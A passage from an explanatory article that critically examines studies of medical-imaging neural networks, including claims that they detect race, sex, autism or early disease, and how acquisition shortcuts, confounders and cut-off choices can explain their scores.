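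A signal at every scale and in nearly every part of the picture is unlikely to be a single anatomical feature. It could come from the composition of tissue throughout the chest, or equally from the exposure or the software that processes the raw X-ray, both of which affect every pixel. The filtering experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they make the imaging process a more plausible source than it would be if the networks had worked only when the ribs were visible.

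### What radiologists can tell

Gichoya and colleagues refer to a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible, but they did not report a formal test of radiologists.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge the sex, age group and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The set contained equal numbers from each group. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only slightly better than guessing on race. CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays and their written reports, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

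This is much firmer evidence than a shared belief that experts can't see race in X-rays, but Yang and colleagues deliberately gave the radiologists no practice, so it only tests untrained people. For the network, they trained a simple statistical model to predict race from CheXzero's internal numbers, using examples labelled with the correct answer. Ophthalmologists also scored near chance at identifying sex until they had a fifteen-minute lesson, and the X-ray study included nothing comparable.

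The network's 0.78 is far below the scores in Gichoya's study. Balancing the groups may have removed some useful proxies, but Yang and colleagues also left CheXzero's weights unchanged, so it could not learn new features for race.

### How the X-ray was taken

Lotter argued in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that part of the racial signal in chest X-rays comes from acquisition parameters. According to *RadDiff* (2026), Lotter holds that such factors make patients of some races look less abnormal, so networks learn shortcuts and overlook disease.

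The direction of the beam is one such parameter. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand. For patients too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and take the picture from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that in a large collection of chest X-rays, the front-to-back view made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients. A network that recognised the view perfectly and used nothing else would tell Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.535.

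That shortcut is real but very weak. Adding it to the combination of age, sex, disease and build that gave 0.65 in Gichoya's study would make almost no difference. Exposure and processing could contribute much more, because they vary in many more ways than the direction of the beam does.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested the idea that race is embedded in the grey levels and not in the anatomy. They reduced each X-ray to a count of the pixels at each brightness level, which discards every shape in the picture, and found that a program could still identify race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.50), so the useful information is probably in how the brightness is distributed. But this doesn't show whether the differences come from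 the patient's body or the X-ray machine, because denser bones and a different exposure would both add bright pixels.

*RadDiff* takes a firmer position, concluding that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. Its method describes in words how two sets of images differ. The test case was a network trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, and the conclusion comes from comparing the X-rays of White and Asian patients. The method cannot establish that conclusion, because a list of differences between two groups of X-rays shows that a network could have used them, but not how much of its score depends on them.

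Other evidence suggests that the model reads the patient's body. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* had experts describe how X-rays changed as a network became more confident that the patient was Black. The ribs, shoulder blades and spine stood out more, which the experts linked to higher bone density. The collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs, and the upper lungs had less volume. The experts warned that some of the findings may reflect unequal care, because doctors do not screen for and diagnose chronic lung disease equally across races. The change in the collarbones could also come from the angle of the X-ray beam, which affects their apparent height as the skeleton does.

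Gichoya and colleagues offer two arguments against the idea that the networks relied on how the images were taken. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site still worked, and networks also worked on images from hospitals that weren't in their training data. Both arguments are good, but neither is conclusive. The same machine takes different pictures of a patient in intensive care and one at a routine check-up. And if Black Americans are more likely to have their X-rays in an emergency department, that could be true in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta.

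The most likely explanation is a mixture of bodily proxies and acquisition parameters, but nobody has shown that the known ones together can produce a score near 0.97, so most of the performance remains unexplained.

### Race and sex in ultrasound of the heart

The evidence is clearer in ultrasound, where performance is much lower to begin with. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The table shows how well the network trained on Stanford videos performed on other Stanford patients and on Cedars-Sinai patients.

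| Prediction | AUC at Stanford | AUC at Cedars-Sinai | Loss of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 0.85 | 30% |
| Black or not | 0.74 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Asian or not | 0.73 | 0.66 | 33% |
| White or not | 0.71 | 0.63 | 40% |

Duffy and colleagues conclude that the prediction of sex carries over to another hospital and the prediction of race does not, but the contrast is weaker when measured by d′. The d′ for sex fell by nearly a third, about as much as the d′ for identifying Asian patients. The main difference is that race was much harder to predict in the first place.

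To show how a confounder can create a result, Duffy and colleagues chose training videos in which race and sex were correlated to varying degrees. In the mildest version, half of the White patients and half of the others were men. In the most extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with race and age, dividing patients at 65. The AUC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and in the most extreme versions it approached the AUC for predicting sex or age itself.

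The formula above predicts this. A network that detected only sex, with an AUC of 0.84, would score 0.84 for race if all the White patients and none of the others were men, and 0.70 if 80% of the White patients and 20% of the others were men. These scores are possible only if the test patients have the same imbalance as the training patients. The network would score 0.5 for race if the proportion of men in the test were the same in both groups.

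Sex imbalances in real hospitals are far smaller than in the extreme case. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients were men, compared with 54.1% of Black patients, so a model that read only sex would tell the two groups apart with an AUC of about 0.515. When Duffy and colleagues matched the groups for sex, the AUC for recognising White patients dropped from 0.59 to 0.57. Their experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high score, but sex alone contributed little to the score in their own data.

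Disease is a stronger candidate explanation. In the Cedars-Sinai data, chronic kidney disease was listed in 41% of Black patients' records and 25% of White patients' records, and heart failure in 53% and 43.5%. A statistical model given only the list of diagnoses distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.59 scored by a network using the standard view of the heart. However, a network that combined four views scored 0.71, and the diagnoses do not account for that.

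Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to X-rays, and this caution is justified. In ultrasound, the patient's medical history predicted race about as well as the image did. In chest X-rays, the images predicted race much better than the combined patient records, scoring over 0.95 compared with 0.65.

### Beer, beans and the year of the X-ray

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, in order to show how easily a network can appear to discover something absurd. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. The networks were surprisingly accurate, but the predictions have no medical basis, according to Dartmouth Health, where the team works.

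A network could predict bean-eating from a knee X-ray by recognising the clinic that took it, without detecting any effect of beans on the knee. Suppose 70% of the people who avoid beans attended one clinic, along with 40% of those who eat them. A network that recognised the clinic from its X-rays would predict bean-eating with an AUC of 0.65. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year of an X-ray, so the images did contain information about how and when staff took them.

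Shortcuts may not fully explain the beer result. On average, men have larger knees than women and drink more beer. A network that recognised men by their knees would therefore predict beer-drinking better than chance from a real feature of the body. Sex would be a proxy for beer-drinking, and the prediction would probably hold up at another hospital, but it would not show what beer does to knees.

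The networks also came with saliency maps. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 essay on the language people use about AI, calls the maps spurious. The software marks some part of the knee as important whatever the network predicts, so a map that highlights a joint isn't evidence that the joint contains the answer.

### A perfect score for autism

A prediction of autism from a retinal photograph is easier to believe than a prediction about beans, because the retina is an outgrowth of the brain and some studies have found slight differences in autistic people's retinas. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on retinal photographs of 958 children and adolescents in Seoul, half of them autistic. The two groups had the same average age and the same proportion of boys. On test images from participants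 the networks had not seen, they made no errors, with an AUC of 1.00.

Kim and colleagues recruited the autistic participants through the hospital's child psychiatry department between April and October 2022, but took the other children's photographs from the eye department's archive, which for this study ran from December 2007 to February 2023. A network that could recognise when or how staff took a photograph could therefore use that information to tell the groups apart. If the archive photographs were spread evenly over those 15 years, only about 4% of them would date from the same seven months as the autistic participants' photographs, and a network that recognised those months perfectly would have an AUC of 0.98 without detecting anything about autism. The real archive may contain a larger share of recent photographs, which would lower this figure.

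The two sets of files differed. Most of the archive images had panels at the top and bottom with the child's age, sex and examination date. Kim and colleagues removed the panels by cropping a tenth of the picture from each end, but this would not remove any difference in colour, sharpness or compression between the two sources.

The networks also needed very little of the retina. Kim and colleagues gradually blacked out the least important parts of each photograph, and the AUC did not noticeably drop even when 95% of those parts were gone. They take this as a sign that the optic disc, which remained, is important in autism. But the disc is the brightest part of the photograph, and its colour and sharpness depend on the camera and exposure as well as the eye.

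Kim and colleagues also trained networks to tell severe autism from milder forms, though they do not use the results to check whether the networks had learned the source of the photographs. Everyone in this comparison came from the patient group, so the difference between the archive and the 2022 photographs could not help. The AUC fell from a perfect score to 0.74 for severity as rated by a trained professional, and to 0.44, no better than guessing, for severity as rated by caregivers. Some drop was to be expected, because severity is harder to judge and the networks had fewer images to learn from. But the AUC would also have dropped if the networks had been telling the two sources of photographs apart.

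A score of 1.00 is itself suspicious, because clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and sometimes disagree or make mistakes. If a network had found a true sign of autism in the retina, its output should therefore differ from some of the diagnoses. The source of each photograph is not a matter of judgement and matches the labels exactly, so a network that detected the source could score 1.00.

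Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all their data came from one hospital and present this as a way to control for differences in how staff take retinal photographs. But one hospital's equipment and software can change a good deal in 15 years. Similar problems affected research on COVID-19. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that networks can distinguish chest X-rays from different hospitals, and that very few of the many models developed during the pandemic performed well in real clinics.

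The shortcut is strongly suspected but not proven. One simple check would be to train a network on the archive photographs alone to pick out those taken in 2022. None of these children was autistic, so success would show that the date can be detected from the files. A better study would photograph autistic and other children with the same camera over the same weeks.

### Testing the retinal sex result

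The result for sex avoids the autism study's basic weakness. To score 0.97 through one shortcut that it recognised perfectly, a network would need a feature 94 percentage points more common in one sex than in the other, such as a camera used for 97% of men and 3% of women. UK Biobank photographed men and women with the same model of camera, and its clinics probably did not separate the sexes that thoroughly by date or place. Several smaller differences could still combine to produce the score. For example, a taller person may sit differently at the camera, and mascara might affect the edge of a picture.

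Researchers can match men and women on other traits so that a network can't use those traits to predict sex. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched the sexes for age, ethnicity, severity of the eye disease and average blood sugar, using 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. Two networks then predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

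Matching ruled out age as the explanation, because the remaining difference of 0.16 standard deviations would give an AUC of only about 0.55 to a network that read age perfectly. The networks had only 2,071 training photographs, which could account for their modest scores, so those scores don't show that matching removed most of the signal. Delavari and colleagues did not match for camera or clinic, so the test rules out some proxies but not shortcuts from the imaging. Some proxies related to disease may also remain, because two eyes with the same severity grade can have different kinds of damage, and the team suspects that diabetes damages men's and women's retinas in different places.

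External validation tests whether a network depends on one hospital's machines and habits, since such a network should fail at another. On eyes without disease at the fovea, Korot's network did about as well at Moorfields as in UK Biobank, though the cameras came from the same manufacturer. External validation also wouldn't detect a shortcut that exists everywhere. If mascara did leave a trace in the photographs, for example, it would do so in both places.

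**Predicting from acquisition data alone.** In this test, the program receives only the camera model, date, clinic, exposure and file size, and tries to predict the trait from them. A high score means that the network could have used these parameters as a shortcut, while 0.5 means that they offer none. In UK Biobank, the camera model would score exactly 0.5 for sex, because everyone was photographed with the same model. In the autism study, the date alone might score almost perfectly. The test would miss anything that wasn't recorded, such as a change in lighting.

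If a network still works when the relevant anatomy is masked, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) applied this test to chest X-rays and found strong evidence of shortcuts. In fundus photographs, the scores of networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, showed no sign of a shortcut. The paper warns that such a network may still be using the wrong feature within the right region.

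For sex, the evidence from masking suggests that the networks read the patient rather than the circumstances of the picture. The Singapore networks did much worse on photographs in which the disc was missing. A shortcut due to colour processing or compression would affect the whole picture, so losing the disc should matter less. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs without the disc may have been of lower quality. In chest X-rays, by contrast, one ninth of the picture was usually enough to predict race.

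Retraining a network on shuffled labels, as Delavari's earlier study did, can reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as test images that leak into the training set. It can't reveal a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the picture, including any effects of the camera. The autism networks would presumably have passed this test.

Some of the best evidence that the sex signal is in the body comes from Yamashita's measurements of schoolchildren. They began to predict sex only as the children approached puberty, and staff would have had no obvious reason to start photographing boys and girls differently at that age.

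The network could still be relying on a proxy, such as the size of the eye. Training and testing a network on men and women with eyes of equal length would show how much of the 0.97 depends on size.

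## Disease that models find before doctors can see it

Several studies from 2026 seem to show networks finding disease before any doctor can see it. This would be far more valuable than predicting a patient's sex from a retinal image, since doctors already know the patient's sex. But doctors can fail to see a disease in two ways. They may overlook a sign that they would recognise if someone pointed to it, or the sign may be one that even experts can't see when they know where to look.

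When a model flags disease that a doctor missed, an expert can look again at the marked spot on the scan. If she now sees the sign, the first reader overlooked it, and a second reader, human or machine, might have caught it. If she still sees nothing and the patient turns out to have the disease, the network may have used something that people can't perceive, at least without training.

News reports often confuse disease that doctors overlooked with disease they could not see. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes aneurysms that somebody had overlooked, since specialists confirmed them by looking at the same scans. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* makes the opposite mistake, saying that doctors would "miss" the early hints of cancer, although the researchers had tried to exclude missed cancers and study only invisible ones.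 24.hu, a Hungarian news site, retold the Live Science article and called the changes almost imperceptible to the human eye, without mentioning that radiologists had caught some of the cancers or that the model raised false alarms. A press release from the study's publisher, BMJ Group, describes patterns that standard CT scans can't see, but the patterns must be in those scans because the model works from them.

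### Aneurysms that radiologists overlooked

An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall, and one in the brain can cause a devastating bleed if it bursts. Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, ran software from the company Aidoc on 3,856 CT angiography scans, which use an injected dye to show the blood vessels. Radiologists read the same scans as usual, without seeing the software's results. When the software and the radiologists disagreed, neuroradiologists examined the scan and decided which was right.

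They agreed on more than 96% of the scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). The table breaks down the positive findings. Russo gives three of the counts, and the 110 and the 11 are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who reported an aneurysm | Real aneurysms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | – |
| Software only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | 11 |

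The software detected 84.6% of the known aneurysms, while the radiologists detected 71.8%. But when the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the software.

The software and the radiologists may have differed only in their cut-offs for flagging a scan. The software raised false alarms on about 1.3% of the scans without a known aneurysm and the radiologists on about 0.3%. Combined with the hit rates, this gives a d′ of about 3.3 for both, which suggests that the software was no better than the radiologists at telling an aneurysm from a normal vessel, and that it found more because it flagged scans on weaker evidence. The bell-curve assumption behind d′ is unreliable at such low false-alarm rates, so the match is only approximate.

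Both hit rates are also too high, because the neuroradiologists reviewed only the disagreements, and nobody counted the aneurysms that both the radiologists and the software had missed. The radiologists found 110 of the software's 165 aneurysms, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of the aneurysms the software missed, the 30 they found were out of 45, leaving roughly 15 that nobody found. The true number is probably higher, because very small aneurysms are hard for both to find. Sanelli, the study's senior author, told Russo that many of the software's additional finds were among the smallest.

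This study could not have discovered an aneurysm that no human could see, because it counted an aneurysm as real only if a specialist could see it. If the software had detected such an aneurysm, the reviewers would have recorded it as one of the 46 false alarms. All 55 extra aneurysms were therefore ones that a specialist could see but that had been overlooked.

The software helped most with patients staying in hospital, where it found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients it found only four more, and false alarms outnumbered real finds. One of the researchers suggested that scans from the wards and the emergency department are more complex, which gives the software more chances to help. In 11,694 scans, a different product also found aneurysms that radiologists had missed, a "substantial number" according to AuntMinnie's *AANS*, a report from a 2025 meeting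 of neurosurgeons.

### Labels that do not depend on anyone's eyes

To show that a network has found something invisible to doctors, researchers need labels that don't depend on a person reading the image. A later diagnosis can provide them. Researchers start with patients who have cancer now, find archived scans the same patients had a year or two earlier, and label those scans "cancer", even though the original reports called them normal. They label scans from people who stayed healthy for several years "no cancer". The network then trains in the usual way, and nobody has to know what the early disease looks like.

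A laboratory test or a different kind of scan can serve the same purpose.

| What the network receives | Where the label comes from | How the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan of the abdomen, read as normal | Diagnosis of pancreatic cancer up to about three years later | The scan may predate any change |
| Brain MRI without contrast agent | Brain MRI of the same patient with contrast agent | Somebody may have outlined the tumour wrongly |
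| Mammogram, read as clear | Breast cancer within the next few years | The cancer may have started later |
| Stained slice of a tumour | DNA test of the tumour | The tissue tested may differ from the slice |

A study can show that the network is right and the radiologist wrong only if the label comes from something other than a radiologist's opinion. Otherwise, any disagreement would count as the network's mistake.

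Later diagnosis is the least exact of these labels, because it does not show that the disease had already left a trace on the scan. Suppose only 64% of the scans labelled "cancer" contained any trace. A network that recognised every trace and never raised a false alarm would have to guess on the rest, and its AUC would be 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.82. So a middling score on such a task may be close to the best any system could achieve. A network may also learn shortcuts from old scans if the patients and the healthy group were scanned at different times or on different machines. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening*, a recent mammogram study, guarded against this by matching each case with five healthy women of the same age, scanned on the same kind of device.

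### Pancreatic cancer on scans read as normal

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it. In *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied 219 CT scans from people who were later diagnosed with the disease, all of which radiologists had read as normal. They compared these with scans from 1,243 people who had no cancer for at least three years afterwards.

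Their program, REDMOD, outlines the pancreas automatically, calculates 968 measurements of its texture and other properties, and keeps 40. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, 90% of these come from images put through wavelet filters, which separate coarse structure from fine. Without the filters, the AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. On 493 scans reserved for testing, REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the future cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. It also flagged 18.9% of the people who stayed healthy.

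GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that two abdominal radiologists also judged the scans, without knowing the outcomes. They flagged 38.9% of the future cancers. Goenka, the senior author, calls REDMOD nearly twice as sensitive as the radiologists and says that the information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception". The ASCO Post also describes the changes as undetectable to radiologists, although the same article gives the share of cancers that radiologists detected.

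The radiologists did better than random guessing. They flagged 38.9% of the future patients but, by Live Science's account, only 7.8% of the healthy people, a fivefold difference. Their d′ was about 1.1, while REDMOD's was about 1.5 at its chosen cut-off, or 1.3 if calculated from the AUC. Much of the apparent doubling in sensitivity therefore comes from REDMOD's lower cut-off. The bell-curve model suggests that the radiologists would have caught about 60% of the cancers if they had raised as many false alarms as REDMOD did, which is at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for REDMOD's own sensitivity (60.0% to 78.7%).

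REDMOD's lead looks larger for scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, where it caught 68% and the radiologists caught 23%. Even at REDMOD's false-alarm rate, the radiologists would have caught only about 42%. But few scans were taken that early. If the test set had the same mix as the full study, about 74 of its scans came from people who were later diagnosed, and roughly 20 of those were taken more than two years before diagnosis. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that these subgroups were small.

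In the study, "visually occult" means that experts see no mass on a scan even when they look again, according to GI & Hepatology News. This is narrower than "invisible", because a scan without a visible mass can still look slightly wrong. A duct may be a little wide, for instance, or part of the gland may have shrunk, and the radiologists may have responded to such signs. Mayo Clinic, where Goenka works, describes the signs as present "before tumors are visible", which fits the evidence better. The study comes closer to showing invisible disease than the aneurysm study does, but nobody has reported showing radiologists what REDMOD measures and asking whether they can see it. An obvious first step would be to show them the filtered images that most of the measurements come from.

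Some of the score could also come from age. According to BMJ Group, the future patients were 69 on average and the comparison group 64, although the researchers matched the groups by age, sex and scan date. If ages within each group had a standard deviation of ten years, a program that read only age from the pancreas would have an AUC of about 0.64. Matching by scan date rules out the kind of problem the autism study had.

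Outside its main test set, REDMOD correctly identified as cancer-free 81.3% of 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 people in a public American collection. These figures indicate that false alarms do not become more common elsewhere, but they do not measure how many cancers REDMOD would catch there. When the same person had two scans some months apart, its result was the same 90% to 92% of the time.

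The review *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* describes an earlier study by Mukherjee and colleagues that reported an AUC of 0.98 for the same task, compared with 0.66 for radiologists. The study used only 155 scans from people who were later diagnosed and 265 from other people, and the pancreas had to be outlined by hand. A larger study with fully automatic software reached only 0.82, which suggests that the first figure was much too high.

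A false-alarm rate of 19% would be a serious problem in practice, because pancreatic cancer is rare. If ten people in a group of 1,000 will develop it, REDMOD would flag about seven of them and 187 of the others, so only about one flag in 28 would be right. Goenka proposes using REDMOD on people already at higher risk, such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes and unexplained weight loss. Doctors have not yet agreed on how to follow up a flag when the scan shows no mass.

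### Brain tumours without contrast agent

Before many brain MRI scans, staff inject a contrast agent called gadolinium. Where a tumour has damaged blood vessels, gadolinium leaks out and makes the tissue appear brighter on the scan, which doctors call enhancement. Doctors would like to use less gadolinium, especially in children and people with kidney disease, but they have generally assumed that nobody can tell whether a tumour will enhance without a gadolinium injection.

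In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 9,980 scans from ten collections. The networks received only the images taken before the contrast injection, and the images taken afterwards were used to label the scans. On 1,109 other scans, the best network detected 91.5% of the enhancing tumours and correctly identified 74.4% of the scans without one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 83.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

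Eleven experienced radiologists tried the same task on 100 scans each, half of them with an enhancing tumour. Their balanced accuracy averaged 69.8%. Ruffle and colleagues combined their answers into a majority vote, which found 77.6% of the enhancing tumours and correctly judged 65.8% of the other scans to have none. On the same 564 scans, the vote has a d′ of about 1.2 and the network about 2.1. Unlike the aneurysm software, the network did better on both kinds of scan, so a different cut-off can't explain its lead.

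Most of the network's lead over the radiologists is in finding tumours. Voting together, the radiologists missed 100 enhancing tumours. The network found 79 of these and missed 14 that the radiologists found. On the scans without enhancement, only the network was right in 30 cases and only the radiologists were right in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

"Majority vote" also suggests more expert agreement than the study had. The test set had only 117 scans without enhancement, so each went to nearly five radiologists on average. Enhancing tumours were plentiful, and each went to an average of 1.2. The vote on an enhancing tumour was therefore usually one radiologist's opinion, and a panel of several might have found more of these tumours.

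Ruffle and colleagues write that capable models may use information that human experts cannot perceive. Their experiment does not test this, as they partly acknowledge, because the radiologists, like the ophthalmologists before their fifteen-minute lesson, had no training in the task. The radiologists also saw no medical history or earlier scans, yet still did clearly better than guessing. A fairer test would give them several hundred practice cases and show them the post-injection scan after each answer.

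In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists worked with the same model, and the collaboration improved both, according to the paper's title. If radiologists do better when they can see the model's prediction, they may be noticing something they had overlooked, or they may just be deferring to the model.

The test patients came from the same ten collections as the training patients, so this was not external validation. The network did somewhat worse on older scans from a London hospital (79.0%) and on children's tumours (73.9%). It found only about half of the smallest tumours (around 0.01 cubic centimetres), but more than 90% of those of two cubic centimetres or larger. How far a doctor could trust it to rule out enhancement depends heavily on how common enhancing tumours are among the patients. In the test set, where 89% of scans had an enhancing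 tumour, a negative answer was right only 51% of the time. If 30% of patients had one, as might happen in routine follow-up, a negative answer would be right about 95% of the time. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI erkennt kontrastmittelanreichernde Hirntumore im MRT auch ohne Kontrastmittelgabe* (2026), which covered the study when a journal published it in September, describes the network as somewhat better than the radiologists.

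### Future breast cancer in clear mammograms

Several programs score a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that radiologists have judged clear. The largest recent comparison, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran four of these programs on 112,621 clear mammograms from two British screening sites that used machines from different manufacturers. 1,225 cancers appeared over the next five years.

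The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72, and only one of the four programs performed significantly differently on the two makes of machine. With the best programs, the highest-scoring 4% of mammograms contained about 20% of the future cancers, or roughly 245 cancers among 4,500 women. That is one woman in 18, compared with one in 92 overall. Women with high scores therefore have five times the average risk, but about 95% of them will not develop cancer in that period.

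Doctors can already estimate risk from information such as age and family history, so image-based programs should be compared with those estimates. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a study in which a standard clinical model had an AUC of 0.61 and five image-based programs scored between 0.63 and 0.67. Combining the two kinds of information gave 0.66 to 0.68, so the mammogram adds a little to what doctors can already estimate.

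A mammogram read as clear can still contain signs of a future cancer. The tumour may already be there, overlooked or hidden behind dense tissue, or the breast may have a texture associated with higher risk although no tumour exists yet. In the British study the programs did better on interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments, with AUCs of up to 0.77. This hints that they were partly detecting tumours that were already present. Detection and prediction overlap enough that *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested programs built for each task on the other. Radiologists also pick up a weak signal of future cancer at a glance, so the information is not wholly beyond human perception.

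Hospitals have begun to use these scores. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a program called Mirai scored mammograms as soon as they were taken, and women with the highest scores could join a study of faster follow-up. The researchers set the cut-off at the top 10% of scores from 114,229 earlier mammograms, and expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 women above it.

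### Gene changes in stained tissue

When surgeons remove a tumour, a pathologist examines thin slices of it stained pink and purple. The stain shows the shape and arrangement of cells but not their DNA, so the hospital normally sends some of the tissue for a molecular test to learn whether a particular gene has mutated. The result can serve as a label for the slide.

In *Classification and mutation prediction from non–small cell lung cancer histopathology images using deep learning* (2018), Coudray and colleagues used such labels to train a network on slides of lung tumours. The network predicted mutations in six genes with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.86. One was EGFR, which matters because patients with certain EGFR mutations can take drugs that target them.

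Campanella and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection*, focused on EGFR and used 8,461 slides from several countries. The AUC was 0.85 on slides from the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.87 on slides from elsewhere. They then ran the program on new patients as cases came in, without letting the results affect treatment, and the AUC was 0.89. This is stronger validation than in any of the scan studies above except the aneurysm study, which also ran on everyday cases.

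With an AUC of 0.89, the program would classify about 81% of slides correctly if half had the mutation, so it can't replace the molecular test. Campanella and colleagues propose using it to decide which patients need a rapid test first, and estimate that this would cut rapid tests by up to 43%.

The network must be responding to something that goes with the mutation, such as the way the tumour grows, because the mutation is a molecular change far too small to see under a light microscope. Pathologists already know that EGFR mutations are more common in some growth patterns than in others, so they can see part of the signal. Nobody knows how much of it they could learn to use, because they have had little reason to practise when a laboratory can test for the mutation.

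## Whether more data and more general models reveal more

The network that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 trained on about 540 times as many retinal photographs as the one Delavari and colleagues used to find signs for their fifteen-minute lesson. The published results partly support the idea that more data reveals more of what experts miss, but the kind of photographs and their labels matter too.

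### Accuracy against the number of photographs

A 2025 paper by Delavari and colleagues lists six results for predicting sex, including two from Berk and colleagues, who trained networks on small collections. The table adds the networks from Bern and Singapore.

| Photographs | Where they came from | AUC for sex | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,746 | Berk and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.66–0.77 |
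| 2,071 | EyePACS, eyes damaged by diabetes | 0.75 | 0.70–0.79 |
| 2,170 | Berk and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.54–0.65 |
| 3,306 | Vancouver, healthy eyes | 0.73 | 0.67–0.79 |
| 135,667 (including test photographs) | Bern | 0.80 | – |
| 172,170 | Singapore | 0.87 for a single photograph | – |
| 173,819 | UK Biobank | 0.93 | – |
| 1,779,020 | UK Biobank and EyePACS | 0.97 | 0.96–0.98 |

The UK Biobank row describes the network built by Korot and colleagues. Their abstract gives a different number of training photographs, 84,743, but their table of datasets shows that this is the number of patients, who had 173,819 photographs between them. The larger number is also consistent with the paper's total for the whole collection. Adding the 1,287 test photographs and the 714 that specialists rejected gives 175,820, five short of that total.

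The last tenfold increase in photographs cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from 7% to 3% and raised d′ from 2.1 to 2.7, although the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.97. Between 3,306 and 173,819 photographs, d′ rose by about 0.7 for every tenfold increase, and between 173,819 and 1.78 million by about 0.6. If the trend continued, another tenfold increase would bring the AUC to about 0.99.

There are good reasons not to trust this trend. It predicts an AUC of about 0.92 for a collection the size of Bern's, but the networks there scored only 0.80 on mixed clinical images. The small studies don't follow it either. Of Berk's two networks, the one trained on more photographs did worse, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so something other than quantity must explain the difference. Scores also depend on the test photographs. The network trained on 3,306 photographs scored 0.73 on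 one test set and 0.66 on another, and only the higher figure appears in the list.

The network that scored 0.75 had trained on more than the 2,071 photographs. Delavari and colleagues trained two networks on those photographs. One had previously learned only to classify everyday pictures, and it scored 0.72. The other, which scored 0.75, had already learned to predict sex from photographs of healthy retinas. If those were the 3,306 photographs from the earlier study, it had trained on about 5,400 photographs labelled by sex. The difference between the two scores could easily be due to chance.

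Training sets also differ in how many photographs they have of each person. The largest had ten times as many photographs as Korot's but only 3.4 times as many people. The Singapore networks had almost as many photographs as Korot's, but from fewer than an eighth as many people. A network learns less about women in general from seventeen photographs of one woman than from one photograph each of seventeen women. This may partly explain Singapore's lower score.

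The comparison between the two largest studies is more informative, because both tested their networks on UK Biobank volunteers. Korot's network trained on 84,743 of these volunteers and the original network on 48,101, yet Korot's scored lower. The original network also trained on EyePACS patients. If they account for its lead, then much of what distinguishes men's retinas from women's is the same in both populations. But the original network's score also came from averaging ten networks that specialists had designed, while Korot and colleagues used an automatic service. More computing time would probably not have closed the gap, because the service was set to stop when further training brought no improvement, and it stopped after the equivalent of about 4,650 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

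The results in the table support the general claim that networks trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs do better than those trained on a few thousand. They don't give a reliable rate of improvement, because they come from separate studies that differed in almost every respect. A proper scaling curve would require training one network design on 2,000, 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million photographs from the same collection and testing it on the same patients each time.

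### Why more examples can reveal fainter cues

To use a cue, a network has to learn which way it points. Suppose a cue differs between men and women by d standard deviations, and the training set contains n people of each sex. The difference measured in the training set will be off by about √(2/n) standard deviations through chance alone. The cue therefore stands out from the noise only if

d > √(2/n), or n > 2/d².

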